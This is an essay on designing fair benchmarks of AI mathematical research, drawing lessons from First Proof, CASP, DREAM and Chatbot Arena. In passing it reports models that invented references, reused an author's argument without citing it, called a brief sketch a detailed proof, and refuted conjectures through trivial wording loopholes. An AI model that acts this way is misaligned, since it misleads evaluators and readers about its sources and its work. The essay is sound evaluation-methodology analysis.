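The difficulty of Richard Schwartz's geometry problem depended almost entirely on whether the solver knew one paper. A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half-twist and its ends joined, and the strip can't be too short for its width. In 1977 Halpern and Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Schwartz worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025. For First Proof he replaced the smooth paper with a surface made of flat triangles, which may stretch and shrink in certain ways, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

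He had chosen this version so that a machine could not simply quote his theorem. Before the test, he predicted in writing that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise his paper as relevant and translate the argument. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could do that fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems translated his argument, and two of them reused the labels from his paper (B, T, D and H) without citing it. The fourth system applied his theorem directly, which is not valid for the new kind of surface, and the referees rejected its proof.

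The change of setting therefore blocked one shortcut but left another open, which was to adapt a known proof to the new setting. Adapting proofs is a useful skill and makes up much of ordinary mathematics, but a reader who sees "solved" next to this problem may wrongly take it as evidence of original insight.

The screening was also weaker than the test. The models used for screening had half an hour, and Gilbert recalls that under zero data retention they made no web queries and invented some of their references. The systems in the test had up to 24 hours and could fetch papers. In the October round, three of the five systems ran with web search on. Organisers could allow web search during screening, but the queries might reveal the problem to whoever runs the search engine. They could instead ask the contributor for the closest papers, which Schwartz could have named in a minute, and see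 whether the screening model can build a proof from them.

### How screening biases the scores

Screening also changes which systems look good. Suppose there are 100 candidate problems and three equally good models, each of which solves 50. Model B is closely related to model A and solves 40 of the same problems. Model C comes from another company and solves only 25 of the problems A solves. If the organisers screen the candidates with A and discard the 50 it solves, A will solve none of the remaining problems, B will solve 10 and C will solve 25.

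| Model | Solved before screening | Solved of the 50 problems left |
|---|---|---|
| A, used for screening | 50 of 100 | 0 (0%) |
| B, a relative of A | 50 of 100 | 10 (20%) |
| C, unrelated to A | 50 of 100 | 25 (50%) |

Anyone who saw only the final scores would conclude that C was far better than the others. In practice, A would probably score above zero, since a model can succeed on a second try or with more time. It would still be at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage grows as models improve, because A's score can fall by up to the share of candidates it could have solved.

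Something like this may have happened in First Proof's second round. One of the four systems, Momus from Princeton, relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been among the screening models and had failed on all ten problems. The other three relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. The organisers had screened with related models but not with GPT-5.5 Pro itself, because its provider did not offer it under zero data retention. So Momus started at a disadvantage. The disadvantage was probably small, since the organisers discarded only two of about 20 candidates at that stage, but it is hard to estimate because technical faults also spoiled parts of the Momus run.

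CASP's preference for proteins that AlphaFold3 predicts poorly has the same effect. If AlphaFold3 does badly in CASP17 and a program of a different design does well, part of the gap will be due to the choice of targets. An organiser can reduce the problem by screening with models that will not be tested. They can also exempt a random sample of candidates from screening and report the scores on them separately. The difference between a model's two scores would then show how much the screening had lowered its score on the screened targets.

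### Sampling conjectures at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, used random sampling instead of experts to select conjectures. They began with 3,030 conjectures, collected from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, that a small language model had labelled as open. They dropped 769 whose papers were not classified mainly as mathematics or fell outside the intended period, and a stronger model removed another 337 that did not seem to be open conjectures. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not count more than others.

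GPT-5.6 Sol tried the conjectures first, with the full paper and web access. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the ones that were left, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. Both could see the earlier attempts but could not search the web. The median attempt cost less than $2. The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Of these answers, 84% passed a review, but the reviewer was a fresh copy of the model that had written the answer, and no expert checked the mathematics.

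Many of the counterexamples were trivial. A reviewing model classified about 60% of those that passed the review in the first two attempts as examples a specialist would try straight away. A considerable share seemed to exploit careless wording. The models refuted one conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another conjecture with a single-vertex graph. The mathematicians who posed these conjectures had almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, and others followed almost at once from known results. The last attempt, with the strongest model, produced more substantial work, and five of its six counterexamples needed a non-obvious choice.

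Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the rate at which AI solves open problems. They are right, because raw conjectures have weaknesses as test material. Mathematicians often state a conjecture without having tried hard to prove it, so an open problem need not be difficult. Its precise meaning may also depend on an assumption made twenty pages earlier or known only to specialists. When the team had a model extract the necessary context for their random sample, a reviewing model often judged it insufficient, even after several revisions of the instructions. First Proof's contributors and referees do this tedious work by hand.

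Random sampling has a great advantage over curation. Readers know how many problems the models tried and how the team chose them, and nobody picked the problems to favor or defeat a particular model. First Proof's score of seven out of ten is for problems that experts selected, so it doesn't show how AI would do on the theorems mathematicians prove in an ordinary month.

An organiser could combine the two by drawing at random from theorems that are proved but not yet public. Two existing benchmarks come close. LemmaBench rewrites lemmas from recent preprints as self-contained statements, and arXivMath has a language model write questions from recent abstracts. But the answers are already online by the time anyone uses these benchmarks. arXivMath also reports that earlier work might already answer 30% of the 20 questions reviewed after a first round of filtering.

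### Whether the supply will last

Unpublished theorems are still plentiful, but sufficiently hard ones with short proofs are becoming scarce. First Proof limited proofs to five pages in its first round and eight in its second, and its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) raised the limit to twelve. Even so, First Proof reports that each of the ten problems in October was solved by at least one system, and the best system solved nine. The limit can rise again, but longer proofs take referees longer to check, and a mathematician who has spent a year on a result may be reluctant to submit it to a benchmark before publishing it.

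The time between choosing a problem and using it has also become a risk. When Gilbert tried her problem on the models in April, they struggled with one step of the proof, which was in combinatorics. Over the following weeks, OpenAI announced so many results in that field that she expected models to solve the step too. Her problem went into the public experiment instead of the benchmark.

A secret proof can also lose its value if someone else solves the problem. This is rarely an issue for CASP, since a computed structure remains a prediction until a laboratory measures the protein, but a correct machine proof that a company puts online is already the answer. OpenAI published its results on 372 problems on 6 October, the day after First Proof's third round of testing ended. If the release had come a week earlier and included one of the ten problems, a system with web search could have found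 the proof. Well-known open problems are the most exposed. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model appears to have solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list ranked by AI. A lemma from the middle of somebody's research is safer because it isn't on any company's list.

Mathematicians' use of AI also reduces the supply of eligible problems. Anyone who worked out a proof with an ordinary chatbot has already shown it to an AI company, so First Proof's rules exclude the problem. If most mathematicians start working this way, eligible problems will come from the few who avoid AI and from those who needed special arrangements to use it, and neither group is necessarily typical of mathematics.

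Faster research could also increase the supply of such problems. CASP reached its hundred targets only when structural genomics projects began measuring proteins in bulk, and AI may similarly produce proofs in bulk. A company with hundreds of unpublished proofs could share them with an outside organiser to test other companies' models, though not its own. Laboratory measurements are even safer to use because reasoning cannot replace the experiment.

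Mathematics has nothing like the PDB's three-week hold. A preprint server could let authors opt in to a three-week delay when they submit a paper, while the organisers drew theorems at random from the delayed papers and ran the tests. The organisers would have a human proof to judge by, a known selection rule, and only a short time in which the answer could leak. During the delay, somebody else might publish the same result, perhaps by using a model, so the authors would probably want something in return, as CASP's laboratories get co-authorship. First Proof's contributors have already discussed whether they should be paid, and Gilbert notes that in business they certainly would be.

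## Running the systems under known conditions

To judge how much of a proof is the AI's own work, readers need to know who ran the system, for how long, with what tools and human help, at what cost, and how many attempts it made. First Proof left all of this to the participants in its February round, so the entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were hard to compare.

### The February round

Participants had from 5 to 13 February to work on the ten problems. They ran their own systems with unrestricted web access, and *First Proof* asked them to share complete transcripts. According to the project's website, an AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help finding the core of a problem.

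OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company judged at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct. Its staff suggested strategies for the model to retry and asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them. They also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model solved two problems at first and at least three more as its training continued, so no single fixed system solved all five. An outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from training, extra attempts or the hints. OpenAI conceded that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

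Google DeepMind was stricter, pasting the problems unchanged into a research agent called Aletheia and never replying to its output (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). The team ran two versions of the agent, built on different models. By the experts' majority verdict, one version solved four problems and the other solved five. Together they solved six, which was the headline result. The team admits that it used its own expertise to choose which version's answer to present for each problem.

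Feng and colleagues thought the rules allowed people to choose among the AI's attempts, but warned that this offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's ability. They also asked whether an AI is still working alone if a reviewer asks it to clarify a technical step. Referees routinely ask this of human authors, but on problems this hard only an expert knows which step to ask about. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI reported computing costs in dollars. DeepMind gave them as multiples of the cost of an earlier solution, and OpenAI gave no figure.

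### CASP's two tracks

CASP puts human help in a separate track. Automatic servers have 72 hours, while expert groups have two weeks and may use any program, paper or insight. According to CASP, some targets go only to servers and the rest go to both tracks. On the shared targets, the difference between the best experts and the best servers gives only a rough idea of what human judgement adds, because the experts also have more time.

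First Proof's benchmark admits only systems that work alone, but in June it also planned a community experiment in which anyone could work with any AI on a few other problems. Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a full transcript and a record of the resources they used, but said they would not formally verify whether the AI had worked alone or whether its answers were correct. Since the benchmark systems and the community participants work on different problems, nobody can measure what the people add. Organisers could fix this by giving both groups the same problems and publishing nothing until both have finished.

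The limit of five models per target also matters. CASP participants number their models, starting with the one they trust most, before they can see the measured structure. The assessment therefore also tests how well they choose among their own attempts. If participants could choose after seeing the scores, a group with a thousand random attempts would look better than one with five good ones.

CASP doesn't limit computing power, but in 2026 the organisers planned to give every group a set of structures from MassiveFold, which runs AlphaFold many times with varied settings. The groups would receive them three days after the organisers re-released a target with its stoichiometry, and could use them for the rest of the two weeks. This would let a small laboratory start from a sample it lacked the computing power to generate, though laboratories with more computing power could still add to it.

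Each group must also file a methods abstract, a short description of how it made its models. Assessors can learn from it which programs a group used, but it rarely has enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Controls are more informative, and recent CASP rounds have included entries from AlphaFold run with standard settings. Many groups build on AlphaFold, so they have to beat those entries to show that their additions help. GPT-5.5 Pro was the equivalent control in First Proof's June round, because two of the three harnesses relied mainly on it.

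### Sending the code to the problems

In some DREAM challenges, the participants never receive the test data. They send a program to the organisers, who run it on a computer that holds the data and send back a score. DREAM used this method in a challenge on mammograms that began in 2016, mainly to protect the patients' privacy. The method also prevents participants from adjusting their answers by hand or studying the test cases.

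First Proof adopted much of this practice in June. Abouzaid and colleagues rented a fresh computer for each system, copied the code onto it, and started it with a file containing the ten problems. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no further interaction. It could call AI models and fetch papers, but only the operator could connect to the computer from outside. The organisers then collected the output, shut down the computer, and published the solutions, code and logs.

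The organisers' rented computers cost less than $35 in total because they ran the harnesses but not the models, which were on the AI companies' servers. The harnesses sent the problems to those servers, so a company could in theory read them as they arrived, or pass them to a person or a stronger model. DREAM's arrangement is stronger because the test data never leave its organisers' control. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", which seems fair for a test that lasts a day and uses each problem once. Only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, can run entirely on an organiser's own hardware.

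### What the runs cost

Because the organisers ran the systems themselves, they could also record what each one cost. The June figures come from Abouzaid and colleagues. The October figures come from First Proof, whose announcement did not give costs for the other two October systems.

| Round | System | Cost of the run | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro | $117 | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 6 |
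| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | $4,799 | 5 |
| June | Momus | $1,014 (estimate) | 1 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | $36 | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | $1,888 | 9 |
| October | Humanize (open-weight) | about $2,000 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra received each problem in a single prompt. In ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led from ETH Zurich, one model writes a proof, another criticises it, and the first revises it (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026, *ProofCouncil*). The model writing the proof can also consult several other models or have a program check a calculation. Every few rounds, a new critic that has not seen the earlier discussion replaces the old one. The harness accepts a proof only if a new critic approves it.

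In June, GPT-5.5 Pro spent between $8 and $16 on each problem, whether or not it solved it. ProofCouncil spent less than $90 on each of the four problems that both systems solved. It spent $1,025 on the two problems that only it solved, and $1,945, or 61% of its total, on three that no system solved. Most of its extra cost therefore came from continuing to work on hard problems, some of which it solved.

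In October, GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per solved problem and ProofCouncil about $210. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra and cost $1,852 more in total, or $926 per extra solution. That may seem cheap to a mathematician who needs one particular lemma, but probably not to one with a hundred lemmas to try. First Proof raises the concern that computing costs could become a barrier to basic research.

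The harness may not explain all of ProofCouncil's two-problem lead over GPT-6 Astra. First Proof lists GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google among the models ProofCouncil used in October, so some of the lead may come from them. ProofCouncil also had $1,888, enough for GPT-6 Astra to attempt all ten problems about 52 times. Some of those attempts might have solved the three problems it missed, but somebody would have to find the correct proofs among about 520 attempts, and much of what a harness does is this kind of checking. A fair control would give the plain model the same budget and a simple automatic way to choose its final answer.

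Organisers can either set a budget, as Adamczewski and Bloom do with $300 per problem, or leave spending unlimited and publish the amount. In June, First Proof limited only time. A time limit is a poor substitute for a budget because a richer team can run more models at once. The UCLA harness and ProofCouncil both took about 23 hours, but the UCLA harness cost $1,613 more. A published cost also leaves out preparation. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 33 other problems before the June test, at about $213 each, which adds roughly $7,000.

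### Web search

*First Proof* allowed unrestricted web search in February because mathematicians look things up, and a test without search would be artificial. The drawback appeared in its own trials. One problem, from the mathematician Martin Hairer, concerned a probability measure used in quantum field theory, and Hairer had already posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro found the answer by searching but did not produce an acceptable solution. It quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

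Turning off search wouldn't remove everything a model learned from published work. Tamara Kolda contributed a problem on computing with incomplete data tables, and the best AI solution was more efficient than her own. She later found the solution's main idea in an existing paper, which the model could have found by searching or recalled from training.

An experiment suggests that the best systems don't depend on search for most of the October problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes running its harness on them offline, and an audit of the logs found no searches. Using mainly GPT-6 Astra, the harness solved eight problems within the time limit and a ninth after the limit was lifted. These figures are less reliable than First Proof's because a language model graded the results by comparing their conclusions with the published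 answers, and nobody refereed the proofs.

The same team's run on the June problems shows how much a score can depend on the conditions. The harness solved eight problems in its first pass. The team then removed the time limit for the other two. For one, it also made the harness consult a model about its strategy before continuing, and the harness solved the problem. For the other, the harness produced only a partial answer, which the team counted as a pass, as First Proof's referees had done with ProofCouncil's partial answer. This brought the score to ten out of ten. The difference from ProofCouncil's six in June can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the later run also used a newer model.

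The cleanest solution is to run each system both with and without search. That would be cheap for a model that costs $36 a run, but not for a harness that costs thousands of dollars. For expensive systems, the organisers could allow search and log every page the system opens. Referees could then check whether the system had found a proof, a closely related proof, or only background material.

### Failed runs

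Software can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In June, ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness stopped trying. GPT-5.5 Pro also needed a second attempt at that problem, which succeeded. According to the Momus team, at least four of its system's calls to the model showed signs of a timeout or of interference between parts of the program. First Proof graded the Momus output as it stood.

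Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved problem 6 without the errors, because it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem. Schmitt and colleagues left the problem out of their own analysis. The choice changes the comparison between the two systems:

| Treatment of problem 6 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempts, and a missing answer is a failure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
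| Leave the problem out | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| A second attempt for both, if ProofCouncil succeeds | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| What happened in June | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

ProofCouncil is two problems ahead under any rule that treats the two systems alike, but only one ahead in the published results, because only GPT-5.5 Pro got a second attempt. Restarting a harness near the end of a 24-hour run is harder than repeating a single prompt, so this could have happened without anyone acting unfairly.

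The organisers should therefore write the rule before they see any results. A reasonable rule would allow every system the same number of restarts when the logs show that the model provider or the organisers' computer failed, and none when the team's own code did. Some cases would still be disputed. OpenAI's servers caused the errors in June, for example, but a harness that waited longer before giving up might have outlasted them. In such cases the organisers can publish the score both with and without the affected problem. They can also prevent some failures by having every system complete a trial run on old problems a few days before the test.

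### How many entries to allow

Keeping only the best of many scores rewards luck as well as skill. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies were doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's rating from its wins and losses.

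Singh and colleagues examined records of two million such contests. They found that the site let some companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had ten in the first three months of that year. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

To measure the benefit, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome because its own models are on the site, but the experiment is easy to understand and repeat.

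LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. It adds that any company may enter as many versions as the site has room for, and that larger companies enter more because they develop more.

The first point is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits the noise when it keeps its best score. Each of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points. The better of two identical copies will then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so choosing among them would also have found models that really were better. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell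 how much of it is due to noise.

Private testing also gave companies data they could train on, because visitors to the site send questions to each version. When the researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its success rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and let each company test no more than about three versions at a time.

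First Proof avoids most of this because each team enters one system and the organisers run it once. But several teams can use the same model. Three of the five systems in October used GPT-6 Astra, and they solved seven, nine and four problems. OpenAI could truthfully advertise the score of nine without having entered three systems itself. Any report of the results should therefore name the harness along with the model.

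### Models the public cannot use

First Proof accepts only models that are publicly available on the day of the test. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use themselves, if they could afford them. The rule also lets outsiders repeat a run. But it excludes some of the strongest systems, including the internal model behind the results that OpenAI published in October. This matters little to a mathematician choosing a subscription, but anyone who wants to know how much of mathematical research AI can already do will get an underestimate, perhaps a large one.

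The organisers could add a separate category for unreleased models. Each company would give the organisers access to a fixed version of its model, and they would run it for the same 24 hours under the same rules on attempts and failures. They should keep these results out of the main table, because readers couldn't repeat the runs.

They would also need some assurance that a model released later under the same name is the one they tested. Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, requires companies to confirm this in writing. If the model isn't public within two weeks of its score, or differs from the tested version, the site removes it from the ranking until it can test the public one. Organisers of a mathematics benchmark could also rerun a few of the problems on the released model, with web search off because the answers would by then be online. A single rerun would prove little, since the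 same model can succeed one day and fail the next, but a large drop over several runs would be a reason to ask the company what had changed.

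## Choosing independent assessors and paying for their work

After a run, someone has to decide which answers are right. A system's developers know it best and will usually do this for free, but they tend to judge their own work too kindly.

### The self-assessment trap

In *The self-assessment trap* (2011), Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky surveyed 57 computational biology papers whose authors had compared their own methods with other people's. None reported that its authors' own method was good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two measures of quality, and when authors used more than two, most methods were not the best on every measure. Journals are partly responsible because they require these comparisons, which makes authors "judge, jury and executioner".

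A survey of published papers can't show how much of this is due to lenient judging, because methods that lose are hard to publish. The survey also had an author with a stake in its findings. Stolovitzky founded DREAM, and DREAM Challenges' *About DREAM* presents blind challenges as the solution to the trap.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) used a better design. It examined programs that clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA, and compared the same pairs of programs in the papers that introduced the newer one and in later, neutral papers by people who had developed neither. The newer program won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the introducing papers, but only 64% of 77 in the neutral ones, counting ties as half a win. Since the pairs were the same in both groups, differences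 in program quality can't explain the gap. The newer programs were better on average, but much less reliably than their developers had reported. However, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and a narrow win counted as much as a large one.

Researchers can favor their own methods without being dishonest. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) describes how researchers adjust a new method to the data they use during development, which gives it an advantage on that data. Buchka and colleagues add that developers look for a bug when their own program gets a bad result, but accept a bad result from a competitor's program. An AI company can easily do the same. If its own model scores badly, an engineer checks the prompt and the server logs, but may accept a rival's bad score because it was expected.

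Biased tables can still be informative about methods their authors had no reason to favour. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics meeting at which every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. Readers of AI companies' announcements can likewise look at how each company ranks the others.

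In mathematics, developers may also be wrong about whether their system succeeded. OpenAI at first believed that six of its ten proofs in First Proof's February round were probably correct. It stopped believing this about one of the six after the organisers and other mathematicians commented.

### CASP's rules for assessors

CASP bars assessors only from the part of the experiment they judge, so somebody who develops programs for RNA could still judge antibodies. This limited ban matters in small fields, where most people who understand the entries also submit them. For example, Marta Szachniuk and Maciej Antczak of Poznan University of Technology belonged to a group that tied for third place in the RNA category in 2022. In 2026 they were assessors for RNA and could not compete in it, so the category lost a strong competitor for one round.

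The ban on writing to assessors protects them from lobbying. The organisers also take advice from leading developers such as David Baker and Google DeepMind's John Jumper, who sit on CASP's scientific advisory board, but leave the judging to the assessors.

Assessors may add new measures of quality. An assessor who has already seen the entries could choose, even unintentionally, a measure that favors one kind of program. CASP therefore asks assessors to build on earlier criteria and, where possible, to report the results by the previous round's criteria as well. If a group ranks first by the new measure and ninth by the old one, readers can see that its first place depends on the assessor's choice of measure.

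Some CASP categories get two separate assessments. CASP's and CAPRI's assessors each judge the protein complexes by their own criteria. In 2022 the organisers of RNA-Puzzles judged the RNA models using measures familiar in their field, while a team recruited by CASP adapted measures developed for proteins. Both teams ranked the same two groups first and second, so the top two places did not depend on one team's choice of measures. A second assessment doubles the work, so a benchmark of AI research probably needs one only where experts dispute how to judge an entry.

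The most convincing check on AlphaFold2 in 2020 came from an assessor who had an unsolved protein structure of his own. AlphaFold2's scores were so high that some of the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, *Science* reported at the time. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who was judging the most accurate models, had X-ray data on a membrane protein from an ancient kind of microbe. His laboratory had failed for ten years to turn the data into a structure, because this requires a rough idea of the shape to start from. With AlphaFold2's model, his team fitted the data in half an hour, and Lupas concluded that DeepMind could not have cheated.

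The test was strong because nobody had the answer, so it could not have leaked, and Lupas had the data to recognise a correct one. One protein could not show how often AlphaFold2 succeeds, but an AI benchmark could include a few problems of this sort. For instance, a mathematician who has searched for years for an object with certain properties may be able to check a proposed example in minutes.

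### First Proof's referees

Assessing a mathematical proof takes more human judgement than assessing a protein structure. For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues asked each problem's author to suggest mathematicians who could grade the solutions. After several rounds of invitations, they had three referees per problem, thirty in all. The organisers gave each AI solution a random animal name, and only the editors knew which system had written it. The organisers assigned two or three referees to each solution based on how intricate it looked, and partly on the problem author's quick opinion.

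The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They had 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each to assess, which required between 78 and 117 reports, or three to four per referee. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgements. The editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict on a four-step scale. It published the reports along with its reasoning, so a reader who doubts a verdict can look up the objections.

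Letting authors suggest the referees is practical, because few other people know who can judge a proof in a narrow field, but authors are likely to name colleagues who share their view of the subject. Richard Schwartz apparently even refereed entries to his own problem on Möbius bands, since a referee of one solution complained that it cited two older papers but not "mine", and the missing paper was Schwartz's. He was the person best placed to notice that a system had borrowed his argument, but he also had a grievance about it. The editors had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible solution for bad citations, and this one passed. A safer arrangement would let authors explain the problem and comment on the reports, but leave the verdicts to others.

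The animal names don't fully hide the systems' identities. On a problem in computability theory, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness built on it produced similar solutions. After a fault, the software of another system, Momus, inserted "Disclaimer" statements into some outputs. A referee who had used one of these systems might have recognised it. Organisers can remove such traces and standardise the formatting, but they can't disguise a model's writing style without rewriting the proof.

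The referees are anonymous too, as Nature noted in its report on the June round. Anonymity protects a mathematician who rejects a rich company's proof, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a referee has worked for that company. Organisers could ask the referees, as First Proof asked the problem authors, not to work for AI companies during the project. They could then publish the thirty referees' names in one list without revealing who judged which proof.

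Several referees read more than one solution to the same problem. One wrote that they had made the same criticism in their review of "another, similar, AI solution". Reading the solutions together helps a referee treat them alike, but any misunderstanding will then affect all of them. An unusually strict pair of referees would lower every system's score on that problem. This might not change the ranking much, but it would change the total that newspapers report, such as seven out of ten.

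### How often expert judges agree

The best-known measurement comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, whose organisers sent 10% of the papers submitted in 2021 to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers. The conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 38%. Still, the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again.

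Judging a proof should be easier than judging a conference submission, because a conference committee also has to weigh importance and originality. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that an editor who sends a mathematics paper to a referee asks five questions at once, including whether the proof is correct and whether the exposition is adequate. An organiser who asks these questions separately can find out which ones experts agree on. First Proof's October round scored correctness, exposition and the citation of earlier work separately.

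Some of the June results suggest good agreement about correctness. On the computability problem, the referees of all four solutions agreed on whether each should pass, and differed only on whether one was essentially flawless or needed minor revisions. On a discrete probability problem, three referees unanimously passed ProofCouncil's solution and three unanimously rejected the UCLA harness's. But ProofCouncil's solution answered only part of the question. Someone who thinks a partial answer should fail will find three lenient verdicts no more persuasive than one, so the organisers have to settle such questions before grading starts.

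A third referee is most useful against ordinary oversights. Suppose each referee wrongly passes or fails one solution in ten, and their mistakes are independent. In a round with 50 solutions, one referee per solution would produce about five wrong verdicts, while a majority of three would produce about 1.4. With two referees, a disagreement reveals a problem, but somebody else has to resolve it. Real mistakes are not independent, because a gap subtle enough to fool one expert will often fool the next. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* observes that the public thinks refereeing guarantees correctness, which is the thing referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long.

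### When an AI can do the grading

Expert reading doesn't scale to hundreds of entries. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, posed eight number theory problems whose proofs were unpublished, and two open conjectures. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that it drew 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. A mathematician reading ten pages an hour would need twelve working weeks to read the proofs once.

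The organisers also tested AI graders by comparing the verdicts of three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) with those of human reviewers on 137 submissions to the eight problems. The models and reviewers rated each proof "correct", "partial" or "major issues". The models agreed with the humans on 66% of the verdicts, while a grader that called every proof correct would have agreed on 39%. On the code that came with the proofs, the models' agreement fell to 54%, no better than answering "partial" every time.

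Sorani and colleagues then had each model prepare before it gave a verdict. A script ran the code and recorded what happened. The model summarised the proof and the code separately, seeing only one at a time, and then listed the conflicts between its summaries. Agreement rose to 63% on code. It fell slightly on proofs, also to 63%, because the models became stricter with good and bad proofs alike. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and combine the three models' verdicts.

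| Human verdict on the proof | Passed by the AI graders, without preparation | Passed by the AI graders, with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 116 of 162 (72%) | 104 of 162 (64%) |
| Partial or major issues | 29 of 249 (12%) | 20 of 249 (8%) |

Errors of this size would distort a small benchmark. Suppose one system solves nine problems out of ten and another solves seven. A grader that passes 72% of correct proofs and 12% of the others would credit them with about 6.6 and 5.4 solved problems on average. Both systems would look worse than they are, and the gap would shrink from 2 problems to 1.2.

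AI graders can probably do better than they did in this experiment, because the three tested were all relatively cheap models. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since only one person evaluated each part of a submission and nobody measured how often two people would have agreed. The reviewers also consulted AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex, so they and the AI graders may have made some of the same mistakes. *QEDBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human grading on university-level proofs, found that several leading models gave higher marks than the human experts did.

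A harder problem is that many systems now contain their own AI grader. ProofCouncil submits a proof only after a fresh AI critic has approved it, so the remaining mistakes are the ones its critics missed. An outside grader built on a similar model would probably miss many of them too. It would then be too generous to ProofCouncil compared with a system that checks nothing, and the benchmark would reward the ability to convince AI graders. For the same reason, a model should not judge a contest it competes in. GPT-6 Astra did this in Lee and colleagues' test of open-ended papers.

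An AI grader is acceptable when it only has to compare the entry with a short, definite answer, such as a number. For a full proof, it can do a first reading and tell the experts where to look, which is how the human reviewers in the Ramanujan Challenge used the summaries. It can also give the final verdicts in a very large test if experts regrade a random sample of each system's entries and the organisers publish the error rates. Readers can then correct the totals. At the error rates of the unprepared graders above, a system that passes on 500 of 1,000 problems has probably solved about 640. For a test with only ten problems, an organiser should pay for human referees.

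Formal proofs are an exception, because an expert only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the program that checks the proof settles one of the referee's five questions and part of a second, so someone still has to judge the rest.

### Public money and its interruptions

First Proof's February round had no funding, according to Harvard FAS. Organisers who want to bring thirty experts together in person, or hire staff to check a hundred targets, need a source of income. Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues (2025) ask in *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress* that benchmarks have both long-lived governance and clear conflict-of-interest policies. In AI these two requirements are in tension, because the companies with the most money to give are also the ones whose systems need testing.

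For years CASP avoided this conflict by relying on funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) lists $638,990 for fiscal year 2024. If NIH paid the same in the other year of the round, the grant came to about $1.3 million a round, or about $10 for each of CASP16's 128,000 submissions. The cost is this low because laboratories supply the reference answers and programs do most of the comparing.

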